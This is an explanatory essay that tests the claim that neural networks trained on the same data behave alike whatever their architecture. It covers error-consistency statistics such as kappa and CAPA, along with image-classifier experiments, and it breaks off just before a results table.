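# Do Different Neural Network Architectures Trained on the Same Data Behave the Same Way?

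## The claim that the dataset decides how a model behaves

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the program does well on a collection of examples, called the dataset. The people who build a network choose both the dataset and the architecture, which is the layout of the calculations that use the weights. Practitioners and researchers disagree about how much the architecture affects a trained network's behavior. James Betker (2023) took an extreme position in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, writing that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else."

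Betker, a research engineer at OpenAI, posted this claim in June 2023 on a personal blog, Non_Int, after nearly a year of training generative models at the company. Betker was struck by how similar the training runs were, whatever the settings. Betker's work on the image generator DALL-E 3 is consistent with this view. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues suspected that noisy captions in the training data kept earlier generators from following detailed prompts, and they got better results by training on fuller captions.

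The five-paragraph post makes several claims without separating them. The most general is that nearly every model trained on the same dataset ends up at the same point, given enough weights and training time. More narrowly, Betker claims that large diffusion models made of convolutional layers produce the same images as image generators with a transformer design. Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. Betker also claims that autoregressive sampling, which builds an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, gives the same images as diffusion.

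Betker infers from these observations that none of the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights), or the optimizer (the rule that computes the adjustments) determines a model's behavior. Betker sees them only as ways to use computing power efficiently to approximate the dataset, and concludes that people who speak of "ChatGPT" or "Claude" are really referring to a dataset.

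One of these claims could easily be true without the others. Convolutional and transformer image generators might behave alike, for example, while language models of different designs did not. The remark about autoregression concerns the training task rather than the architecture, since a transformer can generate images with or without autoregression. The post also contains no measurements, named models or experiments that someone else could repeat. Its evidence is one engineer's experience of a great many training runs, which has some value, but a reader can't tell how Betker compared the images or how similar they had to be to count as "the same." The claim is also testable only if somebody defines "enough" in advance. Otherwise, if two large models differ, a defender can always reply that one of them was too small or stopped training too early.

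Five months later, Betker explained the idea of delivering compute more fully. *Compute Multipliers* (2023) defines a design's efficiency by how much computation it needs to reach a fixed test loss, a score for how badly a model predicts. A discovery that makes training 20% more efficient is then like owning 20% more chips, so someone who thinks the dataset decides how a model behaves still has reason to care about architecture. In *Learned Structures* (2024), Betker names two kinds of architectural change that improve performance at all sizes: those that keep the arithmetic of training stable, and those that give parts of the input new, learnable ways to interact.

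None of this strictly contradicts the 2023 post, because performance for a given amount of compute is different from behavior at a given level of performance. For the same reason, Betker's recommended trial for a new architecture, which is to fix the compute and compare the losses, can't settle the 2023 claim. Settling it requires comparing the behavior of models that perform equally well.

Freethink's essay *There are no new ideas in AI* makes a similar-sounding claim, tracing all four big breakthroughs in language models to new sources of data. But that claim is about what drives progress, and it could be true even if two architectures behaved quite differently after training on the same text.

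### What an architecture is

A network consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes another. In the simplest kind, the fully connected layer, every input number can affect every output number, and each connection has its own weight. Other architectures restrict or reorganize the connections. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) compares architectures by which parts of the input can interact and where the network reuses the same weights.

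A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. Each sum covers only a small neighborhood of pixels, and a grid that detects vertical edges in one part of the image detects them everywhere else. Stacking layers combines information from distant parts of the image, but only gradually. Battaglia and colleagues explain that this design suits photographs because nearby pixels tend to vary together and an image's statistics are much the same throughout.

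A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or small square patches in an image, and relates them through an operation called attention. For each token, the network scores the relevance of the other tokens (in a language model, only the earlier ones), converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses these to take a weighted average of the information at those positions. Any two positions can therefore interact directly, however far apart they are, but the number of pairs to compute grows with the square of the input's length. Transformers also need huge training sets, and *Can Attention Enable MLPs To Catch Up With CNNs?* (2021) attributes this need to the extra freedom that attention gives them.

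A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time. At each step, it applies the same rule to combine the new input with its hidden state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. Its predictions depend only on the updated hidden state, which summarizes the input so far. Recurrent networks were the leading approach in language processing before the transformer, according to *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), but they have limited memory and are prone to vanishing gradients, meaning that the training signal fades as it passes back through many steps.

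State-space models are a more recent variation on the recurrent idea, and the best known is Mamba. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) gives the core of the calculation in two lines:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{T} h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. The matrix $A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ controls what the new input adds, and $C_t$ maps the state to the output. In Mamba, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ change with the input, so the network can learn to store some tokens and discard others. The state stays the same size however long the text is. *Priming* (2026) describes it as a "fading memory" that inevitably loses information as the sequence gets longer. Suppose a name occurs once, on the first page of a long document. A transformer can look it up directly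 a hundred pages later if the whole document fits in its input, but a state-space model can produce it only if its state has retained the name through every update in between. Whether this limit changes the concepts a model learns is still an open question, according to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026).

### What else shapes the result

Besides a dataset and an architecture, training needs an objective, the quantity that training adjusts the weights to improve. An image classifier's objective rewards a high probability for the correct label, and a language model's usually rewards a high probability for the token that comes next. The weights also start at random values, and the examples arrive in small random batches. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines both. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019)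 describes collections of networks that share an architecture and a training set and differ only in their starting weights and batches. The seed baseline is how much such reruns differ from one another.

The dataset is a finite sample from a larger population of possible inputs, called the training distribution. A finite sample never determines what a learner should do with a new input, because different functions can fit the sample exactly and disagree elsewhere. Take three data points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line $y = x$ passes through all of them, and so does the curve $y = x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$. At 2.5, which is between the data points, the line gives 2.5 and the curve gives about 2.1. At 10, which is far out of distribution, the line gives 10 and the curve gives 514.

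Battaglia and colleagues define a learner's inductive bias as what lets it prioritize one solution over another independently of the observed data. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) gives a stricter definition: a minimal set of assumptions that, together with the dataset and the new input, lets one deduce the algorithm's prediction. Without these assumptions, no prediction follows. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) likewise concludes from the no-free-lunch theorem, a result in learning theory, that generalization requires some such set of preferences and that any learner will do better on some distributions than on others.

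So "your dataset, nothing else" can't be literally true, but at least two similar claims are reasonable. One is that the architectures people actually use have much the same inductive bias once they are large. This is plausible because architecture is only one source of bias. Battaglia and colleagues also list the optimizer, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) and penalties on large weights, and two quite different networks may share all of these. The other is that modern datasets are so dense that inductive bias has little effect. The two claims have different implications for inputs unlike the training data, where the density of the data doesn't help and only a shared bias could keep the networks in agreement.

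### Four levels of sameness

"The same behavior" can mean at least four things, the weakest of which is equal accuracy. Two classifiers that each label 90 of 100 photographs correctly have equal accuracy, but they may mislabel entirely different photographs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses this weakest sense when it counts comparable performance across architectures as a kind of universality. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, points out that a single score per model obscures finer differences in behavior.

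Similar average accuracy can hide differences in individual predictions, as an experiment in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) shows. The two networks in each of 20 pairs had different training histories, followed by a common final phase of 10,000 updates. Average accuracy was 98.60% for one history and 98.48% for the other. Yet the networks in a pair gave different predictions on 2.74% of inputs, which is a lot when each is wrong on only about 1.5%.

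Two classifiers are alike in a stronger sense if they get the same items wrong, such as the same ten photographs. Some overlap will occur by chance, so researchers use scores such as error consistency, which corrects for the overlap expected from the two classifiers' accuracies alone.

Stronger still is giving the same wrong answers. Two classifiers may both fail on a photograph of a husky, one labeling it a wolf and the other a sled. They have missed the same item without making the same mistake. (If a task has only two possible answers this distinction disappears, because there is only one way to be wrong.)

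The most demanding level is the same generated output, which applies to models that produce images or text, where there is usually no answer key. Betker's phrase "the same images" could mean the same sorts of pictures in the same proportions, or the very same picture each time. A researcher can test the stricter reading on two diffusion models by starting both from identical noise. Comparing diffusion with autoregression is harder. Betker, in *Better speech synthesis through scaling*, describes both as step-wise probabilistic processes, but an autoregressive generator makes a fresh random choice for each piece of the image, and there is no natural way to start it from a diffusion model's noise. So Betker's claim about autoregression probably has to mean the same sorts of pictures in the same proportions.

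Two classifiers that always give the same wrong answers must err on the same items, and two that err on the same items must have the same accuracy. The reverse is not necessarily true in either case, so each level needs its own test. Generated output also needs its own test, since two models that answer multiple-choice questions identically may still write quite different prose. All four levels concern outputs. Klabunde and colleagues treat the similarity of internal activations as a separate subject, because networks can reach similar outputs through different internal representations.

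### What a fair test requires

To isolate the effect of architecture, an experimenter has to train the different networks on one dataset and, as far as possible, with one objective. The networks should also match in accuracy. If one model is right 95% of the time and another 60%, the first will be right and the second wrong on at least 35% of the items, whatever their designs. But two models at 99% can't disagree on more than 2% of items, so they will seem to agree closely even if they share no errors.

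The comparison also needs the seed baseline. Suppose a convolutional network and a transformer disagree on 10% of test images. If two convolutional networks with different seeds disagree on 9%, changing the architecture added little disagreement, but if they disagree on only 2%, it added much more.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) paired a standard convolutional network with other image classifiers, 82 models in all, and sorted them by how they differed from that base network: only in their random starting weights, in hyperparameters, in architecture, in training objective, or in dataset. Most of the analyses used only models that were between 74% and 78% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The paper acknowledges that a new architecture often needs new hyperparameters to train well, so a comparison between architectures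 may partly be a comparison between hyperparameters.

Released commercial models rarely come near these conditions. Each company assembles its own training data and seldom publishes it, though the datasets may overlap heavily because much of the text comes from the same public web. After the first stage of training, companies train their models further with different examples and objectives. The architectures are often secret too. In *Compute Multipliers*, Betker reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, counts discoveries about training efficiency among the company's most valuable secrets. Outsiders also get only one finished model, without the repeated training runs needed to measure how much behavior varies with the random seed.

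If two chatbots make the same mistake, the cause might be common data, similar architectures, similar later training, or a hard question. There are as many possible causes when they differ. Betker's remark that names like "ChatGPT" and "Claude" refer to datasets is therefore the part of the post that outsiders are least able to check.

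## How to measure whether two models make the same mistakes

The simplest way to compare two models' mistakes is to count the items on which both are right or both are wrong. This count is misleading when the models are accurate. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. Two independent models at 50% accuracy will agree on only half. Agreement therefore rises as models improve, even if they don't become more alike in any other way.

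### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to correct for this. They wanted to know whether image classifiers fail on the same pictures as people do, and they adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure how well two raters agree. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two accuracies, and let $c_{obs}$ be the observed share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance is

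$$c_{exp} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0 if the models' errors overlap as much as expected by chance, 1 if they overlap completely, and negative if they overlap less than expected by chance.

If the two 90% models agree on 94 of 100 questions, then κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Each model misses ten questions, and they share seven of these, compared with one expected by chance. Suppose one model copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the items and answers independently on the rest. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove that kappa equals the copied share when the two models are equally accurate.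 In this example, that share is two thirds.

This interpretation fails when the models' accuracies differ. For models at 95% and 60%, kappa can't exceed about 0.15, even if the weaker model misses everything the stronger one misses. A perfect model has a kappa of 0 with any imperfect one. A low kappa between two architectures may therefore reflect only a gap in accuracy.

### Which wrong answer

Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right. Two models that miss the same ten questions have a kappa of 1 even if they never choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on the questions they both miss. A four-option question has three wrong options, so models that pick among them at random match a third of the time. If the number of options $k$ varies, the chance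 level is the average of $1/(k-1)$ over the questions. This chance level is 0.127 for one of the paper's question sets, where most questions have ten options.

This measure doesn't show how often both models fail on the same question. Two models that both fail on only five of a thousand questions score 100% if their wrong answers match on each of the five.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to cover both shared errors and the choice of wrong answer. It also uses the probabilities that language models assign to the options. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their top choices differ, although their predictions are nearly identical. CAPA's observed term is

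$$c^{p}_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $D$ is the set of questions, $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. The inner sum is the probability that the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected term is

$$c^{p}_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

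where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The last factor is the chance that two random wrong answers coincide. CAPA then has the same form as kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^{p}_{obs} - c^{p}_{exp}}{1 - c^{p}_{exp}}$$

The measures can give very different results. In the table, two models each get 90 of 100 four-option questions right and put all their probability on one answer per question.

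| How the errors fall | Both right or both wrong | Kappa | Agreement when both are wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, random wrong answers | 82% | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| Seven shared errors, always the same wrong answer | 94% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.68 |
| Ten shared errors, never the same wrong answer | 100% | 1 | 0% | 0.46 |

A drawback of CAPA is that it falls when models are unsure. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to the right answer and 10% to each of three wrong answers on every question. Its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0, because random draws from the two would match no more often than the expected term predicts. CAPA comparisons are therefore safest between pairs of models that are about equally confident.

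Both CAPA and the one-third chance level also assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If 80% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two, two unrelated models that both miss it will give the same answer 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore estimate a separate chance level for each question. They compare 38 language models in pairs, and for each pair they use the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to that question match. They also count every case in which at least one of the two models is wrong, so a pair can't get a high score from a few shared errors.

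### Easy and hard items

Wrong options differ in how tempting they are, and questions differ in how hard they are. Differences in difficulty alone can produce a positive kappa. Suppose every model solves half the items on a test, and each model solves each of the remaining items independently with probability 0.4. Accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Any two models agree on all the easy items and on 0.16 + 0.36 = 52% of the hard ones, so $c_{obs}$ is 0.76. The chance formula gives $c_{exp}$ = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and kappa is 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. On the hard items alone, kappa is 0 because the models' errors are independent.

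Geirhos and colleagues read a kappa above 0 as a sign of similar strategies, but this example shows that it can mean much less. They do warn that even identical outputs don't prove a shared strategy. The sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, always return the same sorted list but by different steps.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much difficulty matters in practice. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which gives model $j$ the following probability of getting item $i$ right:

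$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ sets how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ converts the total into a probability. They subtracted these predicted probabilities from the actual results and measured the correlation that remained between models. Accounting for difficulty removed much of the apparent excess agreement in two sets of leaderboard results, which covered 72 and 451 language models. Some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

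That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the items in it look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests (collections of decision trees), fifteen were fully connected neural networks and two were logistic regressions, a simpler statistical method. When the analysis included only the random forests, their errors seemed unrelated. Adding the other programs revealed a correlation among the forests' errors, because some of the "hard" items turned out to be hard mainly for forests. They also prove that a flexible enough account of the items can make any pattern of answers look independent.

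There is therefore no neutral way to correct for difficulty. A photograph might be hard because it is blurred, because the training set contains few like it, or because convolutional networks handle it badly, and only the last is an effect of architecture. An analysis limited to convolutional networks would count all three as difficulty.

### Reruns of the same network

Difficulty raises kappa for every pair of models evaluated on the same test, so comparing one kappa with another is more informative than comparing it with 0. The natural comparison for finding the effect of architecture is the seed baseline, here the kappa between reruns of one network.

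Two training runs of the same network can have nearly equal accuracy and still disagree on many test items. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured prediction churn, the share of test items on which two models give different answers. They trained a convolutional network ten times on each of several image collections, changing only the randomness in training. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, yet two runs disagreed on 15.2% of the photographs. Churn was 5.7% on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and 26.8% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Two architectures that disagree on 15% of ImageNet therefore disagree no more than two runs of this network do.

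Fixing the seed doesn't always remove churn. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Bhojanapalli and colleagues gave every run the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order. Churn fell from about 8% to zero on ordinary processors, but it was still 3.7% on graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly between runs.

Jordan (2023) asked whether some random seeds produce better networks in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Jordan trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest training length, the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. But runs that did well on one half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half, so their seeds suited particular images rather than producing better networks overall. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited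 supply of similar images, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points.

Errors on different images were also nearly independent across runs. In one pair of test images, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If those results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Each image seems to have its own error rate under a given training recipe, with each run's errors drawn almost independently at those rates.

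Kappa between reruns measures how much their errors overlap beyond chance. Two runs with different seeds share no random choices, so this overlap must come from how often each image is misclassified across reruns. These error rates depend on the dataset, the architecture and the rest of the recipe. We can therefore test whether architecture matters by checking whether another design has the same error rates on the same images.

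Researchers have to measure the seed baseline on the same test they use to compare architectures. Jordan found that accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.26 points on sketches of ImageNet objects, which are unlike the training photographs. The variation also depends on which behavior is measured. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a network's answer provably stays the same under small changes to the input. Among ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8% and the gap between best and worst was 83%.

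Even with a seed baseline, a test with many very easy items can hide an effect of architecture. In the earlier example, every model solves the easy half of the test. Suppose two reruns of one architecture have a kappa of 0.5 on the hard half, while two different architectures have a kappa of 0. On the whole test, the kappas are about 0.71 and 0.43, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to less than 0.3. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found this kind of masking in ImageNet. Removing the items that all models get right or all get wrong helps, but researchers should use other models to choose those items. If they used only the two models being compared, those models would disagree on every remaining item.

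### How many items are enough

A kappa from a small test can be far from the value a larger test would give. In the 100-question example, the kappa of 0.67 is based on seven shared errors, and its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

Klein and colleagues compute such intervals by bootstrapping. Many times over, they draw a new test of the same size at random from the original items, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For two models with 75% accuracy and a true kappa of 0.5, the interval is roughly kappa ± 2/√n, where n is the number of items. That is ±0.10 for 400 items, ±0.06 for 1,000 and ±0.02 for 10,000.

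They recommend at least 1,000 items, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. Above 90%, errors are so scarce that a few items can change the result. They also reanalyzed an earlier comparison of 52 image models with human observers, which had used only 160 to 640 images per condition. Every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking, but they still found that people agree with one another more than models agree with people.

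A thousand items is enough to distinguish a kappa of 0.7 from one of 0.4, but not from one of 0.68. Extra items don't make up for too few training runs. Bootstrapping the items shows how much kappa might change on another test, but not how much it would change with retrained networks. A claim about architectures in general needs several runs of each, and the pairs formed from those runs aren't independent evidence. Tieman and Markou had 703 pairs but only 38 models, so they calculated their intervals by resampling the models.

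## Image classifiers of different design trained on the same images

Image classification offers some of the cleanest comparisons between architectures, because research groups have trained dozens of different networks on the same 1.3 million labeled photographs from ImageNet. Mania, Miller and colleagues (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network, to much more accurate successors. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the test photographs. If their errors had been independent, the average would have been 62%, so these averages correspond to a kappa of about 0.6.

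They also studied a program that searches for good architectures. Twenty designs picked at random from those it tried on CIFAR-10 had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of the images, which again gives a kappa of about 0.6.

The agreement is high, but some photographs are hard for any classifier, and neither comparison includes a seed baseline. Later studies tried to find the source of the agreement by using more unusual test images, changing one part of the training at a time, or removing the easiest and hardest photographs.

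### Drawings, silhouettes and misleading textures

In a 2020 paper on error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, on three sets of images that differ from ImageNet's photographs. The sets contained line drawings, black silhouettes, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The average kappa between two networks was 0.62, 0.48 or 0.67, depending on the set. The most similar pair was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, with a kappa of 0.79, even though they have 121 and 18 layers and connect them in different ways.

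People were much less consistent with the networks. On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network modeled on the primate visual system. Its kappa with people was no higher than ResNet-50's, while its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71.

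People identified the shape in 62% to 86% of the cue-conflict images, while the sixteen networks did so in only 12% to 27%. The images alone therefore don't explain the networks' errors, which must come from something the networks share and people don't. This comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because people also learn from different data and in a different way.

The exact kappas are less certain because the drawing and silhouette sets had only 160 images each. By the rule of thumb from Klein and colleagues, a single pair's kappa could be off by about 0.16. All sixteen networks were also convolutional, and the agreement might depend on that.

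### Changing the dataset and changing the design

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models, including vision transformers and networks trained with different objectives. On sketches, most models made similar errors whatever their architecture or objective. The main exceptions were some of the models trained on far larger datasets. These models made errors more like people's.

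The researchers suspected that networks agree because they pick up the same shortcuts from the same data. If so, changing the dataset should reduce agreement more than changing the architecture, unless the new architecture is too limited to use the same shortcuts. They tested this by comparing ResNet-50 with four other networks:

- VGG-16, an older convolutional network with a different layout
- ViT-S, a small vision transformer
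- a second ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that replaces each photograph's textures with those of a painting
- BagNet-9, a convolutional network that classifies an image from tiny patches and ignores how they are arranged

The table gives each network's kappa with the ordinary ResNet-50.

| Test images | VGG-16 | ViT-S | ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | BagNet-9 |
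|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Stylized photographs | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Line drawings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Cue conflict | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Changing the training data lowered kappa more than switching to VGG-16 or a transformer did on all five test sets, though the differences on silhouettes were tiny. The transformer agreed with ResNet-50 less than VGG-16 did on every set. BagNet-9's average kappa was 0.28, slightly below the 0.31 for the network with different training data, so a sufficiently restrictive architecture can evidently change a classifier's errors as much as a new dataset does.

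Each comparison uses a single pair of networks, without reruns, and Geirhos and colleagues didn't match the networks' accuracies. The unmatched accuracies matter most for the kappa of 0.09 on stylized photographs. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet learned from images of this kind, so it should be far more accurate on them than the ordinary ResNet-50, and a large accuracy gap limits how high kappa can be.

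Kappa also doesn't reflect which wrong answer a network gives. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) examined the wrong answers that four vision transformers and a ResNet gave on cue-conflict images. They grouped ImageNet's categories into sixteen broad ones, such as car, truck and dog. Each can be mistaken for any of the other fifteen, which makes 240 kinds of error, and they compared how often each kind occurred in the networks and in people.

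The transformers were closer to people on kappa and on which categories they tended to get wrong, but the ResNet was closer on the full pattern of 240 errors. The two designs must therefore distribute their mistakes differently, but Tuli and colleagues compared each only with people, so their results don't show how large the difference is.

The researchers then trained one transformer and the ResNet further on ImageNet photographs that they had rotated, blurred, recolored or partly covered. Both networks relied more on shape afterwards. The ResNet's errors became less like people's, while the transformer's didn't change significantly. So the same new data affected the two networks differently, although their training schedules also differed.

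### Thirteen versions of one network

Meding and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled experiment. They started with a standard ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and made twelve other versions, in most cases changing only one thing. Some changes were minor, such as making one extra pass through the training data, showing the photographs in a different order, or allowing the small random variations in a graphics processor's calculations. Others changed the optimizer, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the starting weights or the amount of data. One version used the DenseNet-121 architecture instead of ResNet-18, and another combined several changes.

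Kappa was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Switching to DenseNet-121 made about as little difference as the graphics processor's random variations did. The result was the same when they switched from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, or from VGG-11 to AlexNet. All of these are convolutional networks, so the experiment provides no evidence about transformers.

In one version of the experiment, Meding and colleagues trained one network on half of ImageNet and a second on the other half. The two networks had no training photographs in common, yet they agreed about as much as the others did. Agreement of this kind evidently doesn't require training on the same photographs, as long as the photographs come from the same distribution.

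All thirteen networks correctly classified the same 48.2% of the test photographs, and all thirteen misclassified another 14.3%. Some networks were right and others wrong on the remaining 37.5%. Most photographs were thus either "trivial" or "impossible" for the networks, a pattern Meding and colleagues call dichotomous data difficulty.

A short calculation shows how little the networks need to differ to produce these numbers. Suppose each photograph has a success rate that is the same for every network, and the networks err independently at those rates, as Jordan found for reruns of a single network. Suppose also that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities. The probability that $n$ networks are all right on a randomly chosen photograph is then

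$$\Pr(\text{all right}) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{\alpha+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}$$

and replacing $\alpha$ with $\beta$ in the numerator gives the probability that all are wrong. An average accuracy of 69% and a kappa of 0.7, roughly the values in the experiment, require $\alpha$ = 0.296 and $\beta$ = 0.133. For thirteen networks, the formula then predicts that all will be right on 48.5% of the photographs and all wrong on 13.8%, which is very close to what Meding and colleagues found. Thirteen interchangeable networks would have given nearly the same result.

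### Do easy and hard photographs hide real differences?

Meding and colleagues then repeated the analysis with eleven models chosen to be as different as possible. These included a vision transformer, a recurrent network, a heavily compressed network, a relative of BagNet-9 with larger patches, and CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text. They classed 46.0% of the photographs as trivial for these models, 11.5% as impossible and 42.5% as in between.

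When they removed the trivial and impossible photographs and recalculated kappa, it fell sharply, in many cases to near zero. They concluded that the models' different inductive biases do lead to different decisions, and that including those photographs had obscured this.

The filter itself can lower kappa, because it discards only cases where all the models agree, but the effect is tiny for a group of eleven independent models. If three models answer by coin flip, there are eight equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and removing the two unanimous ones leaves six. Any two of the models agree in two of those six, or a third of the time, compared with the half expected by chance, so kappa is −1/3 even though the models are independent. With eleven such models, the filter removes only 2 of 2,048 patterns, and kappa is about −0.001.

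But real classifiers aren't independent, because they have difficulty with the same photographs. In the calculation with thirteen interchangeable networks, removing the unanimous photographs lowers kappa from 0.7 to about 0.31 for every pair, even though the networks don't differ. Kappa falls because this removes the photographs with the most extreme success rates, and shared success rates were the only source of agreement.

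For the eleven models, a similar calculation gives a filtered kappa of roughly 0.3 if the filter removes only photographs on which all the models agree. The paper is inconsistent about what the filter removes, and one passage describes the trivial photographs as those that all models except one get right. If the filter also removes photographs on which only one model disagrees, the calculation gives roughly 0.1, and kappas near zero would be only slightly lower than those of eleven interchangeable networks.

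A fall in kappa is therefore weak evidence of differences between architectures. The evidence would be stronger if reruns of one network still agreed on the filtered photographs while different architectures didn't. Meding and colleagues plotted agreement among reruns for some versions of ResNet-18, but they didn't use that comparison in their argument, and they had only one copy of each of the eleven models.

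The eleven models also differ in training data and accuracy, not only in architecture. CLIP was trained on 400 million images paired with text, another model used hundreds of millions of additional photographs, and a third was a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Some of the low kappas may come from differences in data or accuracy, which is a problem for a test meant to reveal inductive bias.

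Every "impossible" photograph the filter discards has a label that people thought was right, and Meding and colleagues found that labeling errors explain only a small share of these photographs. In a separate experiment, people who saw one trivial and one impossible photograph could tell which was which 81% of the time. The networks' average accuracy fell from 61% on normally presented objects to 34% on very oddly presented ones, such as those seen from an unusual viewpoint.

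The filter does not distinguish photographs that are hard because of an odd viewpoint from those that are hard because they show several objects but are labeled with only one. If odd viewpoints are hard because they are rare in ImageNet, removing photographs with them from the test would remove some of the best evidence for Betker's claim. Shared failures caused by the single label are much weaker evidence about either data or architecture.

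Which photographs count as "trivial" or "impossible" also depends on which models a researcher includes. Mania and colleagues found that all 66 of their classifiers were right on only 27.8% of the photographs and all were wrong on 4.7%, partly because a larger group is more likely to contain an exception. The researchers also found that errors weren't independent on the photographs outside the easy group. This doesn't contradict the near-zero kappas, because those photographs still included the ones every model got wrong.

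The unfiltered kappa shows that two classifiers behave very similarly on ordinary test photographs. The filtered kappa describes only the photographs on which at least some classifiers disagree. Architecture could matter a great deal on those photographs and still rarely change the answer on a typical one.

### More distant architectures at equal accuracy

Comparing architectures with reruns on the full test set avoids the problems of the filter. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did this by pairing a ResNet-50 with models of matching accuracy and counting the photographs that only one model in each pair got right. The table shows some of their results. The kappas are calculated from their counts and accuracies, taking ResNet-50's accuracy as 76.2%.

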